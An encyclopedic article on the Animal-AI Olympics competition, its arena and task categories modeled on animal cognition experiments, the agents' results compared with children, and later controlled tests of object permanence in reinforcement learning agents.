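# The Animal-AI Olympics and the Case for Testing AI Like Animals

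## The argument for animal tests and the arena built for them (2019–2020)

The Animal-AI Olympics was a 2019 competition for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each entrant submitted an agent, a program that steered a simulated body around a small virtual arena in search of food. The organisers tested the agents on tasks adapted from experiments on animals. Entrants did not see the tasks beforehand. The organisers belonged to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which had members in Cambridge, at Imperial College London and in Valencia. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret, Murray Shanahan and José Hernández-Orallo came from AI research, Lucy Cheke from psychology and Marta Halina from the philosophy of science.

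The tasks came from comparative cognition, the study of mental abilities across species through controlled behavioural experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, researchers in the field study the mechanisms behind animal behaviour and how those mechanisms evolved and develop. Animals can't report what they remember, so experimenters usually put food where it is hard to get and watch what the animal does. Success alone proves little, because the animal may have taken a shortcut, which means passing the test by using an irrelevant cue instead of the ability the experimenter wanted to measure. For example, a rat that finds the food in a maze may remember the route, or it may have followed a trail of scent.

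### How animal experiments rule out shortcuts

In the transparent-cylinder task, for example, the experimenter lays a see-through tube on its side, with food in the middle and the open ends to the animal's left and right. An animal that reaches straight for the food hits the wall of the tube, and has to go round to one end instead. This is a detour task, in which the subject must first move away from visible food to get round a barrier. Psychologists have used such tasks for more than a century. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies on at least 96 species.

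Before the test, each animal practises on an opaque tube of the same shape and learns that the openings are at the ends. The experimenter then swaps in the transparent tube. An animal that bumps into the wall presumably knew the way in but failed to hold back, so psychologists use its errors to measure inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. One project tested 36 species of mammals and birds. Great apes did best, though ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later reached similar scores with far smaller brains.

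That reading holds only if the experimenter has ruled out other explanations. Smell is an obvious one, and in the experiments behind *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, the researchers removed odour cues after every fifth training trial and every third test trial. An animal that has never met glass or Perspex may also bump into the tube because it has not learned that it cannot pass through, rather than because it lacks self-control. Practice is harder to rule out. *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks* concerns birds that had five trials with an opaque cylinder and then two with a transparent one. A bird that goes straight to the side may just be repeating a movement that was rewarded before.

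Repeated testing makes this worse. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how an animal might bump into a barrier, give up, wander off to the edge, see the food from there and take it, then repeat what worked the next time. Edward Thorndike found over a hundred years ago that chickens that had taken one detour about 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shorter path when he opened one. Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens at wire fences, therefore gave special weight to solutions on the first trial. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) say that standard practice is to record only an animal's first experience of a new environment. Actual studies are often less strict; the primate study just mentioned counted errors over ten test trials.

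Experimenters also test one ability with several different set-ups. A study of dogs and wolves shows why, as it found no correlation between how well the animals walked round a barrier and how well they reached round one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes a good example of such testing. Rooks learned to get food out of a clear tube by moving a stick in the right direction; moving it in the wrong direction dropped the food into a trap. The experimenters then moved the tube's working parts to new positions, so that a bird that had merely learned which side to pull would fail. Some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials, which the experimenters took as evidence that they understood how the apparatus worked.

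Even with these controls, the interpretation remains uncertain. Kabadayi and colleagues found little agreement on what abilities a successful detour requires, even after a century of experiments. But the controls do rule out some explanations, and AI testing in 2019 had few like them.

### The case for giving the tests to machines

Crosby, Beyret and Halina (2019) announced the competition in *The Animal AI Olympics*, using AlphaZero as a contrast. This algorithm learns games such as chess and Go to a level above the best humans, but it needs extensive retraining for each new game. An animal in a strange apparatus will usually try something, whereas a trained AI system in a new environment "just fails to behave", as Crosby told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

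Their case combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that researchers should test abilities, using tasks the agent has not practised, and should not mistake skill at one game for intelligence. The second is that nonverbal common sense about objects, space and cause, which many animals have, is a step towards human-like intelligence and the sensible thing to build first.

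For the claim about method, Crosby and colleagues drew up five complaints about standard AI benchmarks:

1. Researchers take many challenges from existing games, such as chess, Atari games or StarCraft, which nobody designed to measure a particular ability.
2. They avoid tasks that look like toys, the cylinder task among them, even when AI cannot solve them.
3. Where a benchmark combines many tasks, they often retrain the same algorithm for each, so that no single agent takes the whole test.
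4. They let the agent train on many episodes of the test task, or on slight variations of it, which makes shortcuts easy to find.
5. They rank agents by a performance score and often overlook how an agent behaved and how much training it needed.

The argument depends mostly on the complaint about training on the test. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand can do well by checking the colour of the ground. Only a different kind of picture, such as a camel on grass, would reveal this. Such a picture is an out-of-distribution test, which differs from the training examples in ways the system could not prepare for.

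Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) showed the effect with mazes in *The Animal-AI Environment*. They trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Both used the same algorithm, PPO, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. One trained on randomised two-by-two mazes, while the other trained in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls, but never in a maze.

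| Test maze | Success after maze training | Success after random-wall training |
|---|---|---|
| Two by two | 99% | 64% |
| Three by three | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's 99% alone would be misleading evidence that it could find its way through mazes, because on the circular maze it was barely better than an agent with no maze experience. The experiment is small, with one selected agent for each kind of training, but it supports the view that a score on familiar material is a poor guide to the underlying ability. It does not show that varied training works better, since the maze specialist stayed ahead on all four mazes, though its lead shrank from 35 percentage points on the two-by-two maze to 2 on the circular one. Shanahan and colleagues therefore count a result as success only if the agent solves the new task at the first attempt or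 after a few, without further training.

Shanahan and colleagues also made the fullest case that agents should learn basic concepts before language. Most tests of common sense in AI had relied on language. In a Winograd schema, the reader must work out what "it" refers to in "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy", and again when "fragile" replaces "heavy". To know what a rock is, the reader has to know what an object is. Understanding falling requires a grasp of motion and space, and connecting the fall to the smashing requires a grasp of cause and effect. Many animals have some grasp of these things without language, so Shanahan and colleagues held that such capacities are conceptually prior to language and that human language rests on them. They wanted agents to learn the basic concepts by acting in rich simulated worlds, and to learn language afterwards. They wrote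 that for systems that learn from text alone, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, the lack of contact with a world was arguably an insuperable barrier to ever fully matching humans in common sense.

This reverses the choice Alan Turing made in 1950, when he proposed judging a machine by typed conversation, a test that no animal or infant could pass. But even if human language rests on a grasp of objects and space, and full understanding includes that grasp, it does not follow that engineers must build these abilities in the same order, or that a machine cannot pick up much of the same knowledge in another way. Later language models made that last possibility hard to ignore. The case for hidden tests of separate abilities does not depend on this argument, because such tests would be useful however researchers build their systems.

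### The arena

Until the mid-2010s the proposal would have made little practical sense. A digital assistant can't be put in a maze, and it has no drive like hunger. Deep reinforcement learning produced agents that learn from images and pursue reward, which makes them similar enough to hungry animals for experimenters to work with.

The Animal-AI environment is a simulated 3D arena in which an agent or a person collects food and avoids hazards. Beyret and colleagues built it on Unity, a game engine that handles gravity, friction and collisions. The floor measures 40 by 40 units inside a wooden fence, and the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent receives its own speed and a square colour image from a single camera, between 4 and 512 pixels on a side. At each time step it can push forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn left, right or not at all. It cannot jump or grasp. The designers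 kept the body this simple so that differences in physical skill would not obscure differences in cognition.

Food comes as spheres. A green sphere ends the episode (a single run of a task), while a yellow one lets it continue as long as other food remains. Red spheres and red patches on the floor penalize the agent and end the episode, while orange patches penalize it for every step it spends on them. The experimenter can add opaque or transparent walls, tunnels and ramps, as well as light and heavy cardboard boxes and L- and U-shaped pieces that the agent can push and use as tools. The experimenter can also hide the scene by turning off the lights, which gives the agent a black image, whereas an animal researcher would put up a screen.

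A short YAML text file defines each arena. It sets the time limit, any periods of darkness, and the position, size, rotation and colour of each object. The program randomly fills in anything left unspecified. A few lines can recreate the cylinder task or produce endless variations for training. Researchers cannot intervene once an episode has begun, so they cannot stop a trial as soon as the subject has chosen, as animal researchers often do. Instead, they can make the choice final by using a raised blue platform, which the agent can roll off on either side but cannot get back onto.

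An agent's score is the value of the food it collects minus a penalty for time. A piece of food is worth its diameter, from 1 to 5, and each step subtracts 1/T, where T is the limit in steps. If the limit is 250 steps, an agent that reaches food worth 1 after 100 steps loses 100/250, or 0.4, and scores 0.6. An agent that reaches the same food at the last moment scores about 0, and one that never reaches it scores −1. An agent passes if its score is higher than the pass mark for that configuration. The organisers generally set the marks so that any agent that collected all the food it could within the time limit would pass, however slowly. Passing therefore depends more on whether the agent found the solution than on its speed. The testbed still reduces behaviour to a number, which conflicts somewhat with the fifth complaint, but the organisers partly made up for this by putting the agents'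 runs online for anyone to watch.

### The twelve categories

The Animal-AI testbed has 300 tasks, each with three variants, for a total of 900 configurations. Crosby and colleagues sort the tasks into 12 categories, most of which are modeled directly on animal research.

| Category | Configurations | What the agent faces | Animal experiments behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | The elements of the arena, one at a time | None |
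| Y-mazes | 69 | Two visible options, one of them better | Preference tests with dairy cattle and red deer |
| Detour tasks | 45 | Food behind a barrier or in a cylinder | Dingoes at a barrier; the cylinder task |
| Radial mazes | 54 | Arms leading out from a hub | Memory for visited arms in two shore fish |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | Hidden food that can be in only one place | Primates searching under cloths and boards |
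| Delayed gratification | 30 | A small reward now or a larger total later | Chimpanzees and an orangutan waiting while food accumulates |
| Support and gravity | 27 | Food that falls or rests on something | Tamarin monkeys searching for dropped food |
| Object permanence | 90 | Food that moves out of sight | Young chicks choosing between screens |
| Numerosity | 90 | Different amounts of food | Primates choosing between plates |
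| Tool use | 126 | Food the agent can get only by moving objects | String pulling; Köhler's boxes and bananas; trap-tubes |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | Familiar tasks with new colours or odd layouts | None |
| Internal models | 90 | Familiar tasks with the lights off for a time | None |

Beyret and colleagues had earlier described ten groups of tests, and later papers group the tests into ten levels. Scores by category and by level are therefore not comparable.

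The introductory tasks are not based on animal experiments because animals do not need them. A psychologist can assume that a dog can walk, sees objects and wants food, but a researcher cannot safely assume the same of an AI agent. An agent that fails a hard test may have failed for a trivial reason, such as never having learned to climb a ramp, and the easy tasks help researchers detect this. The detour category includes nine cylinder configurations, some opaque and some transparent, according to the project's website, Animal-AI Olympics.

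Spatial elimination requires the agent to infer where food is from where it is not. If the agent can see most of the arena and sees no food, the food must be behind the one wall that could hide it. In the primate version, the experimenter hides food under a cloth or a board while the animal is not looking, and a bump or a slope shows where it is. The gravity tasks build on a well-known mistake in which many animals search directly below the point from which food fell, even when a slanting pipe has visibly carried it to one side.

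In the delayed gratification tasks, a green piece of food lies within easy reach while yellow food rolls slowly closer. Taking the green piece ends the episode, so an agent can get both only by waiting for the yellow food first. If each piece is worth 1, an agent that takes only the green one scores less than 1 after the time penalty, while an agent that gets both within the time limit scores more than 1. A pass mark of 1 therefore separates the agents that waited from those that did not.

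Object permanence means treating an object as still existing when it is out of sight. The arena's tasks draw on work with newly hatched chicks, which imprint on a moving object in their first days, meaning that they become attached to it and try to stay near it. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, made such an object disappear and gave the chicks two screens to choose from. The screens differed in slant, height or width, and only one could have concealed the object. The chicks consistently went to that one, even if they had never touched or pecked the object, so their knowledge did not come from handling it. However, *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, reports that chicks are less able to work out where a ball has come to rest from the direction it was moving when it vanished.

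An animal that watches food go behind a screen and then looks there may only have learned to search where it last saw food. Shanahan and colleagues therefore recommend invisible displacement, in which the experimenter moves the object again after hiding it. For example, the experimenter puts food in one of three cups, then swaps that cup with an empty one while the animal watches. An animal that searches where it last saw the food will then choose the wrong cup.

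Tool use is the largest category with an animal model, and the hardest. The agent may have to push a box into a gap to make a bridge, or choose the one movable piece whose shape will drag food off a forbidden patch. Beyret and colleagues judged that nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tests in the battery and that only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had solved the most complex. No single species had taken all the tests, so the testbed's "animal level" combines the best performances of many species.

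### Why the tasks were secret and the arena was not

Entrants received the whole arena, with every object in it, and could build any training configurations they liked. The test configurations stayed on a private server, which reported only how many tests an agent had passed. This division copies the position of a laboratory animal, which has a lifetime's experience of solid things, edges and food but has never seen the apparatus. Agents begin with no such experience but could get it in the open arena, which Crosby and colleagues called a "playground" in their announcement. Fixed walls were normally grey and ramps pink, which helped to keep the tests fair because agents could learn these conventions in advance.

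If the organisers had published the tasks, teams could have trained on them directly, and a pass would have shown only that training works. Secrecy did not entirely remove the problem. Entrants knew the competition drew on animal cognition, so they could read the literature and build their own radial mazes. Shanahan and colleagues warned against something close to this: if an agent trains on finding food hidden in one style of container, passing a test with another style shows very little. They wanted agents to train on entirely different tasks. The competition let entrants choose what to train on, so its hidden tests could detect an agent that had memorised layouts more reliably than one whose designers had guessed the type of test. After the competition, the organisers made all 900 configurations public for research and planned a new hidden set to replace them.

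## The 2019 competition and the comparison with children (2019–2022)

About 60 teams spent four months training agents for the competition. They had the names and brief descriptions of the task groups, but had to guess what to fix from their scores. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, a page from an AI company that supported the competition, says teams received a score for each group, whereas Crosby and colleagues mention only the total number of tests passed.

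### How the winning agent learned

Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called "Trrrrr". Like most entries, it used deep reinforcement learning, specifically PPO. Part of its network processed the camera image and passed the result to an LSTM, a component that serves as short-term memory by carrying information from one time step to the next.

Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, with some details randomised, trained the agent in them, and then studied its behaviour on a set of home-made tests. Makoviichuk changed the algorithm, the arenas or the rewards in response to the weaknesses found, and repeated the process. One change was a small reward for vertical movement. The agent was a ball that could not jump and gained height mainly by rolling up ramps, so it learned to seek them out, which helps when food is on something high.

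Trrrrr received the reward for climbing whether or not there was food at the top, and the reward did not make it the best agent at using ramps. The runner-up, "ironbar", had the best score on the 27 tests that required using a ramp, with 10, according to the project's website, Animal-AI Olympics. On a later task in which food dropped into a hole, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching.

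### Results by category

The organisers compared the entries with a hand-coded baseline agent that has no memory and does not learn. It adds up the colours of the pixels on the left and right sides of the image, then moves towards the colours of food and away from those of hazards.

| Category | Baseline (% passed) | Best entry (%) | Mean entry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
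| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detour tasks | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Weak generalisation | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Internal models | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

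The means include only entries that beat the baseline overall, so they overstate how well the entrants did as a whole. No single entry achieved the best score in every category.

The baseline's scores show how much of each category an agent can pass by chasing colours. In Y-mazes, where both options are in plain view, this is enough to pass almost three quarters of the tests. The baseline fails every detour test because it always heads straight for the food, and every object permanence test, presumably because it has no colour to follow once the food is out of sight. A pass in these two categories is better evidence of the ability being tested than a pass in a Y-maze, but it is not proof, since an agent that wanders will sometimes come across hidden food.

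The average entry did worse than the baseline in three categories, most clearly in support and gravity. The organisers watched the runs and found that many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view. These agents had probably trained mostly on food lying on the ground, and had learned to approach a coloured shape only when it was low in the picture. Because they did not respond to the food, their failures on these tests are weak evidence of whether they could predict a fall. The baseline did not have this problem because it counts colour at any height.

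The website divides the tasks more finely and shows that some averages combine very different results. The ten best teams passed every introductory test with food straight ahead, but only 19% of those with red hazards to steer around. In the detour category, they passed 48% of the cylinder tests and 12% of the rest. Ironbar passed seven of the nine cylinder tests, while Trrrrr had the best score on the other 36 detour tests, passing 12. If both kinds of detour test measured the same ability to hold back from visible food, these results should have been closer.

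Crosby and colleagues also asked which agents were general, meaning that they scored similarly across categories instead of high in a few and near zero elsewhere. Only Trrrrr and ironbar fell on the more general side of the line the organisers drew. No entry solved the more complex tasks, and outside the introductory tests and the mazes even the best agents rarely passed all the variants of a task. An agent that passes one variant but fails a slightly different one has probably not found a general solution.

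### Forty tasks for children and agents

The organisers had assumed that people would find the tests easy. Voudouris and colleagues (2022) checked this with children aged 6 to 10 in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. They used the ten levels instead of the 12 categories. From each level, they randomly picked four tasks that would run in a web browser, and they used one variant of each. Language models were later tested on the same 40 tasks.

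The children watched a two-minute video, took as many practice rounds as they wanted, and then played at home using the arrow keys. Of the 107 who supplied some data, 59 finished all 40 tasks. The researchers then removed every child and agent that had failed two of the four easiest tasks. This left 52 of the 59 children but only 30 of the 54 agents with complete results, so the researchers were comparing the children with roughly the better half of the agents.

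Each subject's score on a task was the fraction of the maximum points earned. The median score was 0.63 for the children and 0.35 for the agents. The average child scored below the average pass mark, but at least six children passed each task, so no task was impossible for a person.

The table shows the gap at each level. The second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half, so 50% would mean the groups were even. The last two columns show where the two best agents would rank among the children; "97th" means a higher score than about 97% of them.

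| Level | Chance that an agent outscored a child | Ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | 35% | 97th | 46th |
| 2. Preferences | 43% | 38th | 72nd |
| 3. Static obstacles | 3% | 12th | 4th |
| 4. Avoidance | 17% | 79th | 75th |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | 13% | 33rd | 48th |
| 6. Generalisation | 10% | 1st | 18th |
| 7. Internal modelling | 19% | 62nd | 74th |
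| 8. Object permanence and working memory | 5% | 25th | 0th |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | 14% | 11th | 11th |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 25% | 32nd | 21st |

The researchers found no significant difference between the children and the agents on food retrieval and preferences. The children did better on the other eight levels, and the gap was widest when a solid object blocked the way or food went out of sight. On one task, both top agents ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food on the other side.

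Ironbar and Trrrrr had almost the same score over all 40 tasks, 0.49, which put each ahead of about a fifth of the children, but they differed on individual tasks. Ironbar passed both level 3 tasks with ramps, and Trrrrr passed neither. Ironbar also passed a delayed gratification task that Trrrrr failed, but Trrrrr passed and ironbar failed another in which the lights went off and on. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that neither agent could delay gratification as such, and that something in the exact layout had probably helped each one.

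Ironbar had won the competition's prize for biological plausibility, for which entrants described their approach in a summary of 1,000 to 1,500 words, according to Animal-AI Olympics' *AAI2019-WBA*. It is unclear whether ironbar also behaved more like a child than the other agents did. One statistical method grouped it, alone among the 30 agents, with the children, but a second method grouped it with the other agents. Ironbar also had the highest score of the 30, so the first result may mean only that it did well.

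### Moving the start and the goal

Two detour tasks, 6-11-1 and 6-12-2, show how sensitive the agents were to layout. Both have the same Y-shaped fence. In 6-11-1, the food is between the arms of the Y, and the agent starts outside, facing the point where the arms meet. In 6-12-2, the agent starts between the arms, and the food is at the point where they meet.

Voudouris and colleagues compared the agents' scores on each task with their scores on an earlier detour task that had the same format but different barriers. The scores differed significantly for 6-12-2 (p = 0.03) but not for 6-11-1 (p = 0.054). The researchers suggested that the agents were using shortcuts, because a subject that understands detours should succeed from either side.

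The statistics only weakly support this. One p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other just above it, and the two tasks were each compared with a third, not with each other. Trrrrr's results are stronger evidence, as it did well on 6-11-1 and very badly on 6-12-2.

The shape of the fence may explain why. An agent that just pushes towards the food could slide along the outside of an arm and round its end, but from the inside the same habit would wedge it into the corner. If so, Trrrrr passed 6-11-1 without making a detour in the psychologist's sense, and its result on 6-12-2 revealed this. The move was perhaps not trivial for children either, since the average child did well on 6-11-1 but scored only around the pass mark on 6-12-2.

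The agents' scores also changed sharply on a simple run to visible food when the walls, floor and ceiling had odd colours (p < 0.0001), possibly because the agents relied on the arena's usual colours. But scores fall with time as well as with failure, so a longer route could explain part of the difference, unless the food was equally far away in both tasks.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The children had some advantages over the agents. They got twice as long for each task, because five adults in a pilot study could not finish several tasks within the agents' time limits. They could also learn from one task to the next, which the agents could not. Even so, the children's scores dropped steadily from level 1 to level 10, so practice did not cancel out the growing difficulty.

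Other differences favoured the agents. They received their speed as numbers, but children had to read theirs off a display while steering. This may be why both top agents beat the average child on two of the four tasks in which the lights went off and on. The agents also had almost no reaction time and could not get bored.

Experience with video games seems to have mattered more than age. The children fell into two loose groups by pattern of scores, and those who often played games with a joystick were more likely to be in one of them. Age did not predict a child's group, and the main analysis found no significant difference between any two ages. However, the age groups were small, from 7 to 16 children, and *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* gives six- and eight-year-olds identical averages to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Still, if the tasks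 had mainly measured how well a child reasons about objects, ten-year-olds would probably have done clearly better than six-year-olds. The result suggests that skill at steering accounts for a good part of a child's score. It also makes it hard to say that an agent performs "like a six-year-old", the kind of statement the researchers had hoped to make. A 2024 study tested children aged 4 to 7.

Tool use shows the same problem. On average both groups did badly on the level 10 tasks. Two of these were versions of string-pulling, in which the subject had to move a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a deadly red zone. Human infants can solve a real horizontal string-pulling task at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants at about 26. Children of 6 to 10 are unlikely to have lost this ability. The hook was too big to see all at once, and the ball could not pull, so a child had to turn away from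 the food and push the handle, or reverse into it. The low scores probably reflect these demands more than any failure to understand hooks.

Some results went against the children. In one object permanence task, food rolls out of a red zone and behind a screen. ironbar succeeded at this task, while the average child and Trrrrr both did poorly. But the average child beat ironbar on two other tasks where the food could be behind any of several screens, so the first result doesn't show that ironbar kept track of hidden objects better than children do. In the full competition, ironbar passed only 23 of 90 object permanence tests, though this was the best score of any entry.

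Such comparisons risk what the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, called "anthropofabulation," or judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. Psychologists had long worried about crediting animals with too much. Buckner worried about the opposite mistake, in which researchers fail an animal for missing a standard that people do not meet either, or ignore the help that people get. In some studies, for example, children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while chimpanzees faced strangers through a sheet of Plexiglas.

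Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, extended the argument to machines and cited the Animal-AI Olympics as a sign of how ambitious the comparisons had become. He also answered the frequent complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Ten minutes with a new toy, he argued, should count as tens of thousands of examples for an infant, because the infant sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays the experience later. By that count, a six-year-old has had an enormous amount of training on solid objects before entering the arena. The amount of training the agents had is unknown because entrants did not submit their training arenas.

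In response to this charge, Voudouris and colleagues pointed out that people are often worse at "simple" tasks than researchers assume. Children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10, and adults sometimes avoid a trap that could not catch anything. The researchers therefore measured what children actually do. Some children passed even the tasks with pushable blocks, so the researchers argued that including those tasks did not inflate human ability.

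This shows that humans can do the tasks, but the average child scored below the average pass mark. Treating a pass on every test as the ordinary human standard would therefore be Buckner's mistake, and the children's actual scores are a better basis for comparison.

In 2020, Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies vision, made a related distinction between performance, which is what a subject does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that performance may not reflect competence when people and machines take a test under different conditions. Firestone proposed three remedies, listed in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*: limit the machine as a human is limited, limit the human as the machine is limited, and adapt the task to whoever is taking it.

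Voudouris and colleagues cited Firestone in support of their design, arguing that a shared environment makes the comparison fair. It did limit the children to the same view of the arena and the same few movements as the agents, and the doubled time limit adapted the task to the children. But nothing slowed the agents down or made them read their speed from a display, and the researchers accepted that reaction time and the way each side controlled the ball could have affected the results. They also called for a more objective measure of difficulty, because people had defined the ten levels by their own sense of what was hard.

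Firestone's distinction also applies to the agents' failures. An agent that ignores food high in its view will fail a gravity test even if it could work out how objects fall, much as a child who cannot use the controls will fail a hook task. The children's lead on eight levels is too large and consistent for the longer time limit alone to explain, and it is good evidence that these agents could not handle unfamiliar layouts as well as children could. It is weaker evidence for the study's more specific conclusion that the agents lacked abilities such as object permanence. To support that conclusion, researchers would need to show that an agent passes a control task that has the same layout and demands but keeps the food visible, and fails only when the food is hidden.

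## Later versions and controlled tests of object permanence (2022–2025)

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues introduced control tasks of this kind in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). Their battery, O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), is built in the same arena and has more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence, compared with 90 in the original testbed.

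A single hidden-food task can't establish object permanence, because both success and failure have several possible explanations. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of food that rolls to the left and disappears behind a screen. An agent that keeps track of the food may steer so badly that it runs out of time. Another may reach the food without keeping track of it, because going forward and then left earned a reward in training.

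O-PIAAGETS includes control tasks that keep the food in view, which help rule out bad steering as the reason an agent fails. The battery also hides food in several ways, so a shortcut that works in one kind of task fails in another.

### Three ways of hiding food

The three-cup task comes from a set of tests for primates. At first the agent cannot move, and it watches food drop out of sight into one of three walled areas, or cups. It must then climb a ramp into one cup and cannot get out again, so it cannot search the cups in turn. The walls are equally wide, so heading for the largest hiding place does not help either. In the controls, the walls are transparent or missing.

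In the grid task, the agent looks down from the top of a large ramp as food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to go to that hole and drop in. There are no walls to head for, and a random guess among 12 holes succeeds about 8% of the time. In the controls, the holes are too shallow to hide the food.

An agent could pass both tasks by going to the place where it last saw the food and searching from there. The chick task, based on Chiandetti and Vallortigara's experiments with screens, rules out this strategy. Food rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side while the agent cannot move. In the blackout versions, the lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the food is behind a wall and the place where the agent last saw it is empty. The agent has to work out where the food is from the direction it was rolling,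 or from which wall could hide it, because there is only one wall or only one is tall enough. In the controls, the food ends up in plain view.

The chick task has its own weakness, because an agent that always goes behind the largest wall will often pass. That habit fails in the other two tasks, but an agent could still pass much of the battery by going behind the largest wall when one stands out and otherwise going to where it last saw food. High scores on all three tasks would make object permanence the most likely explanation but wouldn't prove it.

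### Agents built to fake it

Burden and colleagues looked for a way to work out an agent's abilities from its passes and failures. They wrote a statistical model in which each ability has a level and each task makes a demand on it. For memory, the relation is

performance = σ(memory ability − time the food is hidden), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1. If the agent's memory lasts exactly as long as the food is hidden, the value is 0.5, and if it lasts two seconds longer, the value is 0.88. The model multiplies the values for object permanence, navigation and vision to get the chance of a pass, with some allowance for noise. Because it multiplies them, good eyesight cannot make up for an inability to steer. A computer then estimates the ability levels that best explain the agent's test results.

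The researchers tried the method on 68 entrants from 2019, but nobody knew those agents' true abilities. To check the method, they split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents by specifying their abilities and simulating their results on 2,188 tasks. The other team saw only the results and had to describe the agents.

Burden and colleagues report that the second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did well with "Achilles heel" agents, which had object permanence but one hidden weakness, such as trouble with red zones or a pull to one side. It misjudged an agent that nearly always failed when the wall hiding the food was bright green. The model did not include wall colour, and the team attributed the failures to a slight problem with red zones.

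The method failed on both "fraudsters", agents that simply went to where they had last seen the food. The model placed them at the top of its scale for object permanence. They passed 99% and 94% of all the tasks, and failed mainly in the chick tasks, where going straight to that spot led them into a red zone. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with hidden food, and the model gave these no more weight than any others, even though they could show that the agents lacked object permanence. This is a good reason to report scores separately for each type of task.

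### Thirty children and ten trained agents

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested object permanence in AI agents and 30 children aged 4 to 7. The children came to a Cambridge laboratory and used a hand-held controller to help "Farmer John" find apples. They played 11 tutorial tasks as often as they liked, then 38 hidden-food tests. The agents attempted 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 required object permanence.

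Five of the trained agents used PPO and five used Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that also learns a model that predicts what happens next. Dreamer-v3 looked promising because an agent that predicts its surroundings might learn that food behind a wall is still there. For each algorithm, the researchers used five training courses:

1. Basic tasks only, such as reaching visible food or climbing a ramp.
2. Basic tasks and 300 controls.
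3. Basic tasks and all the controls.
4. Basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hidden-food tests.
5. Basic tasks, all the controls and 300 hidden-food tests.

The baselines included agents that acted at random and a hand-coded heuristic agent that moves towards visible food, away from red zones and around walls, but has no memory of hidden objects. An agent had to outperform both to count as showing robust object permanence.

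The children passed 73.6% of their tasks, the heuristic agent 42.8%, and the best trained agent, Dreamer 3, 20.2%. The children took a different mix of tasks, but this explains little of the gap. Weighting the heuristic agent's scores to match the children's mix lowers its total only to about 39%. The table gives the pass rates by type of task.

| | Basic | Cups, food visible | Cups, food hidden | Grid, food visible | Grid, food hidden | Chick task, food visible | Chick task, food hidden |
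|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Heuristic agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Dreamer 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
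| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| PPO 2 | 35 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 3 | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| PPO 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

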